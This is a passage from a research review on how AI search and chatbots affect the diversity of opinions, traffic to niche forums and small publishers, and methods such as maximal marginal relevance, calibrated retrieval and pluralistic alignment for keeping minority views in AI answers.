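*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) is the best test of whether such shifts bring people together. It is separate from DeliberationBank, the collection of opinions used to test summaries. In the study, 4,088 people in the United States each talked with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters of them discussed policy proposals, and the rest discussed travel. The researchers compared the results with earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample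 of citizens read balanced material, questioned experts and discussed the same proposals in small groups.

The six models had similar effects on opinion, and across the 65 proposals the average shifts tended to go the same way as in the polls. However, opinions did not converge:

| Change on a scale from 0 to 10 | Deliberative polls | Conversations with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of opinions | −0.13 | +0.10 to +0.11 |
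| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 (not significant) |

The spread of opinions grew significantly during the AI conversations, but not significantly more than among people who talked about travel (p = 0.07). This is evidence against levelling but only weak evidence for echoing. Deliberative polls may produce a different result because participants must answer people who disagree with them, while chatbot users choose which questions to ask.

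Discussion with other people may be important. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports that discussion brought the most extreme members of a group closer together in all three conditions tested, and most of all when members had first reflected on the issue with an AI guide. The guide did not affect the direction in which opinions moved, so there was no sign that it steered everyone to one side.

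AI answers could also change what people think others believe. Someone who reads only the majority view may conclude that nearly everyone holds it, even without adopting it. The closest experiment, *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), had Americans talk to chatbots that represented their own political side or the opposing one. When a chatbot from the other side agreed with them, they felt warmer toward that side and thought its members' views were closer to their own. It is still unknown whether a summary that omits a minority view makes that minority seem smaller.

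### More topics in a newspaper's search

Most of these participants researched subjects that someone else had picked. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed a randomised experiment on readers of *The Washington Post*. Between 1 October and 7 November 2024, 26,639 people who searched the newspaper's site saw ordinary results, and 10,922 also saw an AI answer above them that cited up to five articles.

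The researchers sorted articles into 58 topics and calculated the effective number of topics, using the same formula that Wright and colleagues applied to claims. That number rose from 4.6 to 5.6 for the average reader and from 44.4 to 46.4 for each group as a whole. The ten most popular topics lost share. Readers also had more in common, because consumption of the most widely read topics rose by 69%. Attention still spread out because consumption of all other topics rose by 95%.

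Some of the gain in variety comes from how the researchers counted. They credited a reader with the topics of every article that an AI answer cited, whether or not the reader finished the answer. When they counted only articles that people opened, variety per reader did not differ significantly between the groups. But the opened articles did shift toward less popular topics, which is firmer evidence that the AI answers led readers to new topics.

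An answer that gives only one side of a tariff dispute still adds to a reader's range of topics, so that range does not measure how many viewpoints the reader sees. The AI answer also came with the list of links and drew on one newspaper's archive, so these readers gave up less than someone who reads only a Google AI Overview.

### Better ideas for each person, fewer for the group

The clearest evidence of levelling comes from experiments in which people use AI to produce something. Lee and Chung asked people to invent gifts, toys or new uses for household items, with or without ChatGPT, and to submit one idea each. Outside raters scored ideas from people with ChatGPT higher than ideas from people who worked alone or used a search engine, according to Penn Today, a University of Pennsylvania news site.

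In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed the data and compared the ideas with one another. People using ChatGPT produced narrower sets of ideas across five experiments, according to the trade publication HR Dive. The overlap was most striking when people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Of the ideas produced with ChatGPT, 94% overlapped with someone else's, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Every idea from the group without AI was unique.

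Individual ideas can score higher even as the group's ideas become more alike, because raters score one idea at a time. The ninth person to propose a Build-a-Breeze Castle can earn as high a mark as the first and has no way of knowing about the other eight. People in Salganik and colleagues' music market converged because they could see what others had chosen, whereas these participants converged without seeing one another's work because they had consulted the same model.

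The 94% figure depends on the number of participants, since a larger group has more chances to overlap. The task, making a toy from a brick and a fan, also leaves little room for variety. Still, the group without AI did the same task and did not converge. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a separate 2024 experiment in which ChatGPT users each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas also grew more alike.

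Meincke's explanation, in a Knowledge at Wharton article, is that the ideas all come from the same underlying distribution. The researchers recommend varying the prompts, starting from human ideas and trying several models. Trying several models may help less than it seems, since many models in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests compared time to a river.

### Suggestions that change how people write

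Unlike a chatbot used for brainstorming, autocomplete offers words to people who haven't asked for ideas and already know what they want to write about. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people from India and 58 from the United States. Each wrote at least 50 words in English on a favourite food, public figure and festival, and in a request to a boss for leave. About half of the Americans and 36 of the Indians saw suggestions from GPT-4o whenever they paused, and could accept or ignore them.

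With suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. The suggestions changed more than their choice of subject, as the Indians also described their own food and festivals the way an outsider might. Both groups wrote more efficiently, but the Indians gained less even though their style changed more.

The groups were small, with only 24 Indians writing unaided, and everyone wrote in English. A test in Hindi, or with a model trained mainly on Indian writing, would help show whether the cause is the model's cultural leaning or autocomplete in general. Still, the result fits Wright and colleagues' finding that models' claims match English Wikipedia better than local-language versions.

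Editing doesn't fully undo such changes. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 people wrote a paragraph about a political proposal, then edited an AI-written version until it reflected their opinion. More than 10,000 readers, who didn't know which version was which, still perceived the writers and their opinions differently in the two versions. So someone with an unusual view could keep it but still give readers a distorted idea of it.

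### From paid sessions to ordinary use

In nearly all of these experiments, paid participants spent a short session on a subject the researchers chose. Developers have since replaced many of the models, including the GPT-4 version used by Sharma and colleagues and the GPT-4o used by Agarwal and colleagues. Newer models may differ in how much they echo users' views or make their writing more alike.

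Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much the artificial setting matters. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in a survey.

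| Persuasion | Shift in opinion (standard deviations) | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of remarks in ordinary use | 0.034 | 1 point (not significant) |
| One open conversation in a survey | 0.36 | 21 points |

Basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had encountered a mention of it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to increase exposure. By the end, 40% still had not encountered one. Even if the other 60% accounted for the whole effect, it would be about 0.06 standard deviations among them, only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Rare exposure therefore explains only part of the difference between the two effects, and passing remarks must also persuade less than a conversation about the subject.

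Someone who asks an AI search system about basic income has already raised the subject, so rare exposure to it is not an obstacle. The closer comparison is a side experiment in which Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. Participants' opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. But they had to hold that conversation, whereas a searcher can read one line of an answer and leave.

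## Field data on niche communities and small publishers

When someone reads an AI answer without visiting the sites behind it, a newspaper loses an advertising view and a small forum may lose a future member. Minority views need places where people discuss them, and AI answers could weaken those places. If fewer people arrive from search, fewer newcomers join, members write fewer posts, and later AI answers have less to draw on.

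Suppose a forum about clover lawns gets 1,000 visitors a month from search engines. If 1% of them join and a fifth of those become regular posters, the forum gains two regulars a month. If it also loses 1.5 regulars a month, it grows slowly. With 40% fewer search visitors, it would gain only 1.2 and would shrink. This assumes the visitors who stop coming were as likely to join as those who still come. If AI answers mostly keep away people who wanted one quick fact, the forum might gain almost as many members as before.

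### How many clicks AI answers take away

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published widely quoted figures on Google's AI Overviews in July 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. In March 2025, 900 US adults let Pew record their browsing, which included 68,879 different Google searches. About 18% of these searches produced an AI Overview.

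| What people did after seeing the results page | With an AI Overview | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link inside the AI Overview | 1% | – |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

These figures show a correlation, and people who type long queries and questions, for which Google tends to show AI Overviews, might click less often anyway. Chapekis and colleagues accounted for the length and form of each query and for each person's habits. The gap remained, although it was smaller for longer queries. They did not account for the subject of the search. They also collected the results pages in April, after the searches, so some pages may have gained or lost an AI Overview in between. Google called the method flawed and the set of queries unrepresentative, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication.

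Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested cause and effect with a randomised experiment. In the United States, 1,065 people installed a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For some of them, the extension hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95% of people in this group and the group with normal results noticed no change or were unsure.

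According to PPC Land's report on the June revision, when a search triggered an AI Overview, people who saw it made 0.37 clicks on ordinary results per search, compared with 0.62 among people for whom the extension hid it. This drop of about 40% is slightly smaller than the 47% gap in Pew's data, so AI Overviews probably caused most of Pew's gap. They appeared for about 41% of searches and made no difference to the rest, which implies roughly 16% fewer clicks to outside sites across all searches.

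In their experiment, Agarwal and Sen found no difference between the groups in how long people stayed on the pages they opened, how often they left within ten seconds or how often they went back to the results. These findings don't support Google's description of the remaining clicks as higher in quality. The clover forum would therefore probably lose some people who might have joined.

Most of the lost clicks came from searches for information, while searches for a particular website showed no clear change. Existing members who search for a forum by name will still reach it, but a potential newcomer who asks how to keep a lawn green without mowing is less likely to discover it.

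Chatbots send visitors to other sites even less often. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) tracked American households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025 and recorded a visit to an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and after 31.1% of Google queries. The comparison is uneven because people also use ChatGPT for tasks that need no website, such as drafting an email. However, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded link clicks from it in those ten months.

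### Small sites and large sites

Agarwal and Sen found that the first ordinary result lost the most clicks. Grossman and colleagues' audit showed that first results come disproportionately from very popular sites, so this pattern gives no reason to think that small sites bear most of the loss. Traffic records, however, suggest that they do.

Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports data from Chartbeat, a company that measures traffic for thousands of client websites. Over two years, page views from search engines fell by 60% at small publishers, 47% at medium ones and 22% at large ones. The effect on a site's total page views also depends on how much it relies on search. At these rates, a small publisher that got half of its page views from search would lose 30% of its total views, while a large one that got a quarter from search would lose about 6%.

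Chartbeat's data do not isolate the effect of AI. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that search visits to news publishers held steady until May 2024, then fell after Google launched AI Overviews that month and changed its ranking system in August. The ranking change may also have hurt small sites more than large ones. Chartbeat defines small publishers as those with between 1,000 and 10,000 page views a day, and many hobby forums would fall below that range.

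*The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of chatbots. The study followed 2,041 households that began using chatbots regularly between December 2022 and December 2023, and compared those that had already started with those that would start later. From about the twentieth week, the new users made 21.7% fewer searches than before. Their traffic to small sites fell, while their traffic to the largest sites did not change.

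UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports a 41.8% fall in traffic to the least visited sites, a group of about 4.5 million that together receive a quarter of all traffic. The seven most visited sites receive another quarter.

That is almost twice the fall in searches. A gap that large is possible because people gave up about a third of their searches that used a question word and kept searching for sites by name. But the estimate comes from about 2,000 households and counts browser requests, not readers. The 4.5 million sites include small sites of every kind, so the figure does not show what happened to communities. The data end in 2023, when chatbots rarely searched the web or gave links. Newer chatbots can send some visitors back to sites, but they can also answer more of the questions that used to require a search.

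Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Beyond Search*, using records from the same browsing panel for 2019 to 2024. After people started using chatbots, they visited a greater number of different websites, and the increase lasted. The links they followed from chatbots were no more concentrated on a few sites than those they followed from search engines. Shi and colleagues found that ChatGPT's referrals, taken together, were less concentrated than Google's.

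The findings may be compatible. Someone can visit 25 sites a week instead of 20 and still load far fewer pages on the small ones. A wider spread of visits helps small sites only if total visits don't fall too far. If the share going to small sites rises from 30% to 40% while total visits fall from 100 to 60, small sites go from 30 visits to 24.

The number of sites chatbot users visit varies with whether they use a chatbot instead of a search engine or alongside one. In a separate group of 308 people, Gholami and colleagues found that chatbot users visited an average of 20.8 sites in browsing sessions with both tools, 17.1 in sessions with only a search engine, and about six in sessions with only a chatbot. People probably use both tools for larger tasks, so the chatbot may not have caused the extra visits.

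### Posts on Stack Overflow and Reddit

A forum can lose visits without losing posts, because most visitors never write anything. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compare the main estimates of changes in activity in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*. For Stack Overflow, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) found that activity fell 25% relative to other websites after ChatGPT's release. More recently, Xue and colleagues estimated an average fall of 14%, growing to as much as 27.9% over time. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) also found a fall on Stack Overflow but none in Reddit's communities for software developers.

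Reddit's other communities are harder to assess because they were already changing at different rates. Ibrahim and Zaki compared each of three groups of communities with 90 hobby communities. The groups were 26 communities where people ask for practical information, such as legal or technical advice, 29 that offer personal support, such as those for grief, and six for idle curiosity. They counted posts from December 2021 to May 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and over the same months a year later, after it. They then repeated the calculation for 66 earlier dates on which nothing comparable had happened.

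| Type of community | Change in posts around ChatGPT's release, relative to hobby communities | Average change for the 66 earlier dates |
|---|---|---|
| Practical information | +5.1% | −0.4% |
| Personal support | −1.8% | +11% |
| Curiosity | −18.3% | −18% |

Posts in the curiosity communities fell sharply, but they had been falling at the same rate for years. Without data from those years, a researcher could easily have attributed the drop to ChatGPT. For practical information, the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%, well below the 25% fall on Stack Overflow.

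Totals could have stayed steady despite a loss of human posters if AI-written posts had replaced theirs. Ibrahim and Zaki ran detection software on 274,411 posts, some from before the release and the rest from 2024 and 2025. The share of AI-written posts had grown by two to three percentage points more in the information communities than in the hobby ones. Hiding an 8.3% fall in human posts, the smallest that earlier work had reported for Reddit, would have required a gap of about five points. Two detectors found no such rise among comments, but neither could reliably recognise comments written by some of the newer models.

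The study is less reassuring about niche communities. It used hobby communities as its baseline, so it would have shown no change if AI answers had reduced posts by the same percentage in hobby and information communities. Ibrahim and Zaki also left out communities with few posts, such as the one for whittling, because a handful of posts could distort the results.

### What holds a community together

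Burtch, Lee and Chen attribute the contrast between Stack Overflow and Reddit to Reddit's stronger social fabric. Someone who asks on Stack Overflow why a program crashes wants a fix, which a chatbot can often supply. Someone who posts in a Reddit community for developers may also want to compare experiences or get recognition from people in the same job, so part of a reply's value is that a person chose to write it.

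Padilla and colleagues' data support the contrast itself. After households took up chatbots, their traffic to Stack Overflow fell, while their traffic to Reddit and Wikipedia did not change significantly. This result does not depend on comparing one forum with another, but only 287 of the households used Stack Overflow often enough to be counted.

The explanation is less certain, because the two sites differ in more than their social ties. Stack Overflow mostly hosts questions that a language model answers well. A rival argument is that people may find it easier to confide in a machine that does not judge them, in which case the most personal communities would lose members first. The support communities in Ibrahim and Zaki's data had on average been growing faster than the hobby ones until around ChatGPT's release. But the changes for the earlier dates ranged from −17% to +27%, so this could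 be ordinary variation, and Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that their data cannot settle the question.

A community built around an unusual opinion probably resembles Reddit's developer groups more than Stack Overflow, since members come partly to be among people who share their view. These ties help keep existing members but do little to attract people who do not know the community exists. Reddit can show its communities to people already on the site, whereas a forum on its own website depends much more on links and search engines. Reddit's stability is therefore weak evidence that independent forums are safe. People with unpopular views may also prefer a private conversation with a chatbot to posting publicly.

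None of these studies reports separate results for independent forums, minority-language outlets or outlets that publish minority opinions. Chartbeat's small publishers and Padilla and colleagues' 4.5 million small sites are the nearest substitutes, but the data on both groups show little about viewpoint.

### Wikipedia and its language editions

Wikipedia combines the two types, since most readers want facts but volunteers write the articles. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses its language editions to measure the effect of AI Overviews. Google introduced the feature in the United States in May 2024, but not until 2025 in the countries where most readers of German and French Wikipedia live. The researchers therefore compared about half a million English articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French versions.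 From May to December 2024, visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French ones. The estimated loss is about 100 million visits a month.

About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole loss had occurred there, American visits from search would have fallen by 12% to 14%. The actual drop is probably smaller because Google extended AI Overviews to other countries, including the United Kingdom and India, in August 2024.

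More recently, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views across the whole site were about 8% lower in 2025 than a year earlier, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The foundation blamed both generative AI and social media, but the figures do not isolate a cause.

These studies provide little evidence about obscure subjects or small languages. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan excluded the least-read articles by including only those with at least ten visits a month from search in both languages. German and French are also among Wikipedia's largest editions. A similar fall in readers could do more harm to an edition with a few dozen active editors, where losing even one or two potential editors would matter. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also cite a study of ChatGPT's effect by Lyu and colleagues, which found that views of new, popular articles fell more when the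 text resembled what ChatGPT would write. The evidence that people edited those articles less was weaker. It is therefore plausible that fewer readers lead to fewer contributions, but the effect is poorly measured even for Wikipedia, which publishes its own data.

### Forums that gained readers

AI answers can also lead people to forums. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) studied 105,012 Reddit communities from January 2024 to July 2025. Google's rules stop AI Overviews from citing sexually explicit material, although ordinary results still include it, so the researchers could compare 34,329 adult communities, which AI Overviews cannot cite, with 70,683 general ones.

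After AI Overviews expanded to more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the general communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%. The number of new posts did not clearly change. Small communities gained the most in relative terms:

| Subscribers in December 2023 | Extra comments per day | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 238 | 0.7 | 49% |
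| 239 to 2,080 | 6.1 | 56% |
| 2,081 to 12,385 | 11.1 | 36% |
| More than 12,385 | 35.3 | 10% |

This is the best evidence that AI search can help niche communities. In the audits, forums appeared much less often in AI citations than in organic results, but even a few links could bring many new people to a little-known community.

The size of the gain is uncertain. On average, comments rose from 105.4 to 114.5 a day in the general communities and fell from 32.3 to 28.8 in the adult ones. The estimated gain of 12.6 comments adds the two changes together, so more than a quarter of it comes from the decline of adult communities. That part is a benefit of AI Overviews only if general communities would also have declined without them. Reddit also signed a licence deal with Google in February 2024. Zhang and colleagues found no jump in comments within 30 days of that deal, but a slower effect would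 not have shown up in that time.

The gains were also more than twice as large in communities built on opinions, advice and personal experience as in those built on facts, probably because a short summary of a discussion makes some people want to read the rest. Most of that advantage disappeared after the worldwide launch in August 2025 of Google's AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions on Google's own page. The estimated gain in opinion and advice communities fell from about 17 extra comments a day to fewer than 5, about the same as in the communities built on facts. The data after the launch cover only four months, but they suggest that a design that answers every follow-up question takes away a reason to visit the forum, and opinion forums are where minority views are most likely to find an audience.

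In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people whose searches all went to AI Mode made 0.36 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.53 among people with normal results. Many participants dropped out or found ways around AI Mode, so those who remained may not be typical.

### Licence deals and uncited use

Licence deals, in which an AI company pays to use a publisher's content, could make up for some of the lost visits, but they have gone mainly to large organisations. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) argues that large publishing houses are big enough to negotiate payment, while small and medium-sized businesses that run websites often lack the bargaining power. Agarwal and Sen warn that licensing might concentrate payment and visibility among companies that are already powerful. They also note that payment does not replace the direct relationship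 with readers that visits create. For example, Google pays Reddit under a licence deal, but a small community on the site needs people to talk to more than it needs Reddit to earn money.

A site is in an even weaker position when an answer uses its content without naming it. The chatbots in Padilla and colleagues' study mostly answered from training alone, so a programmer could get a fix that a Stack Overflow user had worked out years earlier and never learn where it came from. AI search can also get around a site's access restrictions. *Great Disappearance Acts* cites a 2025 account of AI tools that reconstructed paywalled articles by searching social media and other sources.

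Rare material is the most vulnerable to uncited use. When a thousand pages explain how to sow grass, an AI answer doesn't depend on any one of them. But if only one forum thread explains how to keep clover alive in deep shade, an answer that repeats the explanation without a link gives the reader everything the thread had to offer, and the thread's author gets no visit or reply.

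## Ways to keep minority views in AI answers

Outsiders may see a niche forum's views only through AI answers, even if the forum keeps its members. A view can drop out when the system chooses web pages, when the model writes the answer, or when the interface hides part of the answer. Researchers have proposed remedies for each stage but have tested most of them offline, often with language models as judges, so the evidence is more about what answers contain than what readers learn from them.

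### Retrieving pages that differ

The oldest remedy is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein proposed in 1998. The system picks pages one at a time, and each time it takes the page with the highest value of

λ × (similarity to the question) − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity to any page already picked)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance counts against novelty. When λ is 1, MMR is ordinary ranking by similarity.

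Suppose a system needs two pages about weeds in a lawn and has three to choose from. Page A recommends herbicide, page B repeats A in other words, and page C recommends keeping the clover. A is the most similar to the question, at 0.90, so the system picks it first. The other two then score as follows:

| Page | Similarity to the question | Similarity to A | Score if λ = 0.5 | Score if λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
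| B (herbicide, reworded) | 0.88 | 0.95 | −0.035 | 0.697 |
| C (keep the clover) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.150 | 0.590 |

The system picks C if λ is 0.5 and B if λ is 0.9, and the choice flips at about 0.75. But if C argued against herbicide in much the same words that A uses to recommend it, its similarity might be 0.80 to the question and 0.90 to A. At λ = 0.5 it would then score −0.05 and lose to B, the reworded copy. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* that two pages that disagree often share a vocabulary, so MMR penalises retrieving both.

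Test results are mixed. Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, collected 3,208 contested questions with an average of 2.3 viewpoints each and checked whether the top five retrieved passages together expressed all of them. With the best retriever, they did so for about 40% of the questions. The pooled top 100 passages from several retrievers covered every viewpoint for 89% of the questions, so the missing views were usually available. MMR raised coverage in four of eight combinations of retriever and text collection, at best from 30.6% to 33.6%, but in all eight it also retrieved more passages that expressed none of the viewpoints.

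Searching separately for each viewpoint worked better. GPT-4 first generated possible viewpoints, and the system then searched for each one and took the top passages from each search in turn. Coverage rose in six of the eight combinations. One likely reason is that the retrievers favoured passages that agreed with the wording of the query. Google's query fan-out could do something similar if one of its extra searches looked for opposing arguments. *DIVERGE* (2026) uses a model to turn an answer written from a particular viewpoint into a new search question. These methods only find viewpoints that the model generates, and post-trained models tend to generate the same few.

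MMR can also make ordinary answers worse. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), it consistently lowered ranking quality in specialised collections. In *Finding the Right Balance*, Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the conflicting results. Choosing more varied pages helps when near-duplicates crowd the list and the question needs several pieces of evidence, but it hurts when the candidates are already distinct, because it brings in less relevant pages. They propose using MMR only when the effective number of distinct pages is lower than the number of pieces of evidence needed. A question about a date needs only one, so its ranking would not change.

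That rule would also suit contested questions if each known position counted as a piece of evidence, but Brouillette and colleagues did not test it on opinions. In practice the decision is often cruder. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two common frameworks for building such systems, offer MMR as a single switch that is off by default, with no advice on when to use it.

### Giving each view a share of the places

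MMR has no target, so it provides no way to judge whether one dissenting page is too few or too many. Calibrated recommendation, which Steck described in 2018, sets a target. If 70% of the films somebody has watched are romances and 30% are action films, a calibrated list of ten has about seven romances and three action films.

*WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026, all at Amazon) applies the idea to opinions. In its example, 60% of a hotel's guests are satisfied and 40% complain about noise. Ranking by similarity can fill the list with comments from satisfied guests, so the summary leaves out the noise complaints even though every sentence in it is true.

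To measure the distortion, the researchers put each review on a scale from −30 (strongly negative) to +30 (strongly positive) and calculated the Wasserstein distance between the chosen reviews and all of them. The distance is the share of opinion that would have to move to make the two match, multiplied by how far it would have to move. If satisfied guests are at +20 and complaints at −20, choosing five reviews could give these results:

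| Five reviews chosen | Distance from all guests' opinions |
|---|---|
| Five satisfied | 0.4 × 40 = 16 |
| Four satisfied, one complaint | 0.2 × 40 = 8 |
| Three satisfied, two neutral | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |
| Three satisfied, two complaints | 0 |

The third row shows a weakness. Two lukewarm reviews earn as much credit as one real complaint, even though neither mentions the noise.

On Yelp hotel reviews, the average distance was 13.6 with ordinary retrieval, 8.7 with MMR and 2.8 with a method that kept only on-topic reviews and then minimised the distance. Part of MMR's variety came from off-topic reviews. Only 14% of the reviews it chose discussed the feature the question was about, such as breakfast or the pool, compared with 40% for ordinary retrieval and 94% for the new method.

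The effect on the finished answers was smaller. A panel of five language models compared answers based on five reviews each. They preferred the calibrated version for 51 of 156 questions and the ordinary version for 8, and rated the other 97 ties. A simpler method that spread the choice across the scale without a target won 54 and lost 7. Calibration had an advantage when the judges considered whether an answer showed how common each view was, but not when they considered only whether it mentioned every view. So a system may not need calibration just to include minority views, but it does need it to report how common they are.

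Calibration also does little for very small groups. In the earlier example, a view expressed in 5% of the passages would get only half of one of the ten places. Marozzo and Iannicelli (2026), in *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, set quotas for each sentiment, emotion and topic before a model summarises the opinions, and round them to whole numbers. With 40 places, a topic that makes up 1% of the opinions has a quota of 0.4, which rounds to zero. The simplest version of their method also fills its quotas starting with the opinions that use the most typical words for the main topics, so an unusual reason for a common position is among the last to be considered.

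Reserving at least one place for each distinct view avoids the rounding problem but can overrepresent small views. If eight views have 2% support each, they would take eight of the ten places and leave two for the view that the other 84% hold. A platform could instead reserve two places and rotate the small views through them. Each answer would then include fewer views, but each small view would still appear in a quarter of the answers.

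Retrieving a wider range of opinions can narrow the range of people they come from. Agrawal and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Thakur's, labelled posts on forums for online sellers by sentiment and author before indexing them. The retrieved posts matched overall opinion more closely, with a distance of 7.2 instead of 8.9, and people preferred the resulting answers in 79% of comparisons. But the posts came from fewer kinds of seller, covering 68% of business size bands, down from 78%.

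### Grouping opinions before writing

Even with a balanced set of pages, a model can leave out the minority view when it writes. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* describes a way to combine the views outside the writing model, much as the staged summaries of parliamentary debates did. In its test on film reviews, one model reduces each review to simple beliefs, such as "pacing: negative", on seven fixed aspects. A formula then merges all the critics' beliefs by finding the overall verdict with the smallest total disagreement. Finally, a language model puts that verdict into words.

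Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the summaries from 1 to 10. The table compares them with summaries for which the model had to combine the reviews by itself:

| Model | Covers the opinions: unaided | Covers the opinions: merged first | Shows the disagreement: unaided | Shows the disagreement: merged first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 1.5 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 3.8 | 7.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
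| Qwen3 (14B) | 7.2 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 5.1 |

Merging helped the weak models substantially, made little difference to Qwen3, and made GPT-5 worse at showing disagreement. Since the large AI search products run on strong models, they would probably gain little from it.

The formula may also explain GPT-5's loss. Suppose that six critics praise a film's pacing and four dislike it. "Positive" conflicts with four critics and "negative" with six, so a formula that simply adds up disagreements picks "positive", the majority's verdict. The four critics' view can reach the answer only if the writing stage receives their number along with the verdict. A view that fits none of the seven aspects is lost even earlier. Grouping by belief is sound, but a platform that wanted to protect minority views would do better to pass on a list of beliefs with a count for each than a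 single merged verdict.

### Answers that set out the range of reasonable views

Sorensen and colleagues, in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), describe three ways for a model to serve people who disagree. An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. A steerable model answers from a particular viewpoint when asked to. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some population does, so a view held by 30% of people appears in 30% of replies.

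Only the Overton version guarantees that someone who asks once and reads one answer will see the minority view. The distributional version shows every view to some readers but shows each reader only one. A steerable model helps people who already know which view to ask for.

According to *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, measuring the Overton version takes two numbers. Coverage is the share of the views people actually hold that the answer includes. Validity is the share of the views in the answer that people actually hold. If people hold five views and an answer gives three of them plus one invented view, its coverage is 3/5 (60%) and its validity is 3/4 (75%). Without validity, a model could score well by listing every position it can make up.

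Current models leave many viewpoints out of their answers. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), asked 1,209 Americans how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their views. The average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, where 1 would mean that every viewpoint was represented. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes training models directly to represent multiple viewpoints, which could counteract some of the narrowing that ordinary post-training causes.

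### Statements that represent groups in proportion

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a process that produces a short list of statements, rather than one text for everybody, and assigns each participant to one statement. A language model drafts the statements and predicts how each participant would rate them, and a voting procedure chooses which ones to include.

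The procedure comes with a mathematical guarantee. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. If any 20 people would all rate a missing statement at least 4 out of 5, then at least one of them must already be assigned a statement they rate 4 or higher. In general, the guarantee covers a group only if it makes up at least 1/k of the participants, where k is the number of statements, so a view held by 5% of people would need a list of 20 statements. The guarantee requires satisfying only one member of the group, and it holds only to the extent that the model's predictions are accurate. In a trial on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants said that the five statements represented them mostly or perfectly.

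The Habermas Machine writes a single statement for a group and protects minorities by letting members object to it. In experiments by Tessler and colleagues, the statements it rewrote after members' criticism gave the minority more weight than its share of the group. People can explain in a written objection what is missing and why, which they can't do with a vote. An AI search system has no group to consult when a question comes in, but many contested questions come in thousands of times a day. A platform could ask people who hold less common views to criticise its standing answers to those questions, then rewrite the answers.

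### When agreement across camps leaves out small groups

Another popular idea is to prefer statements that people on both sides accept. Community Notes, which X uses to attach explanations written by users to posts, is the best-known example. It doesn't simply count votes. Its algorithm models each rating as

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

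The algorithm uses the ratings to place the positions along one line, which in practice often resembles the left-right political divide. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for the ratings and the note's helpfulness score stays low. X displays notes whose score is high enough.

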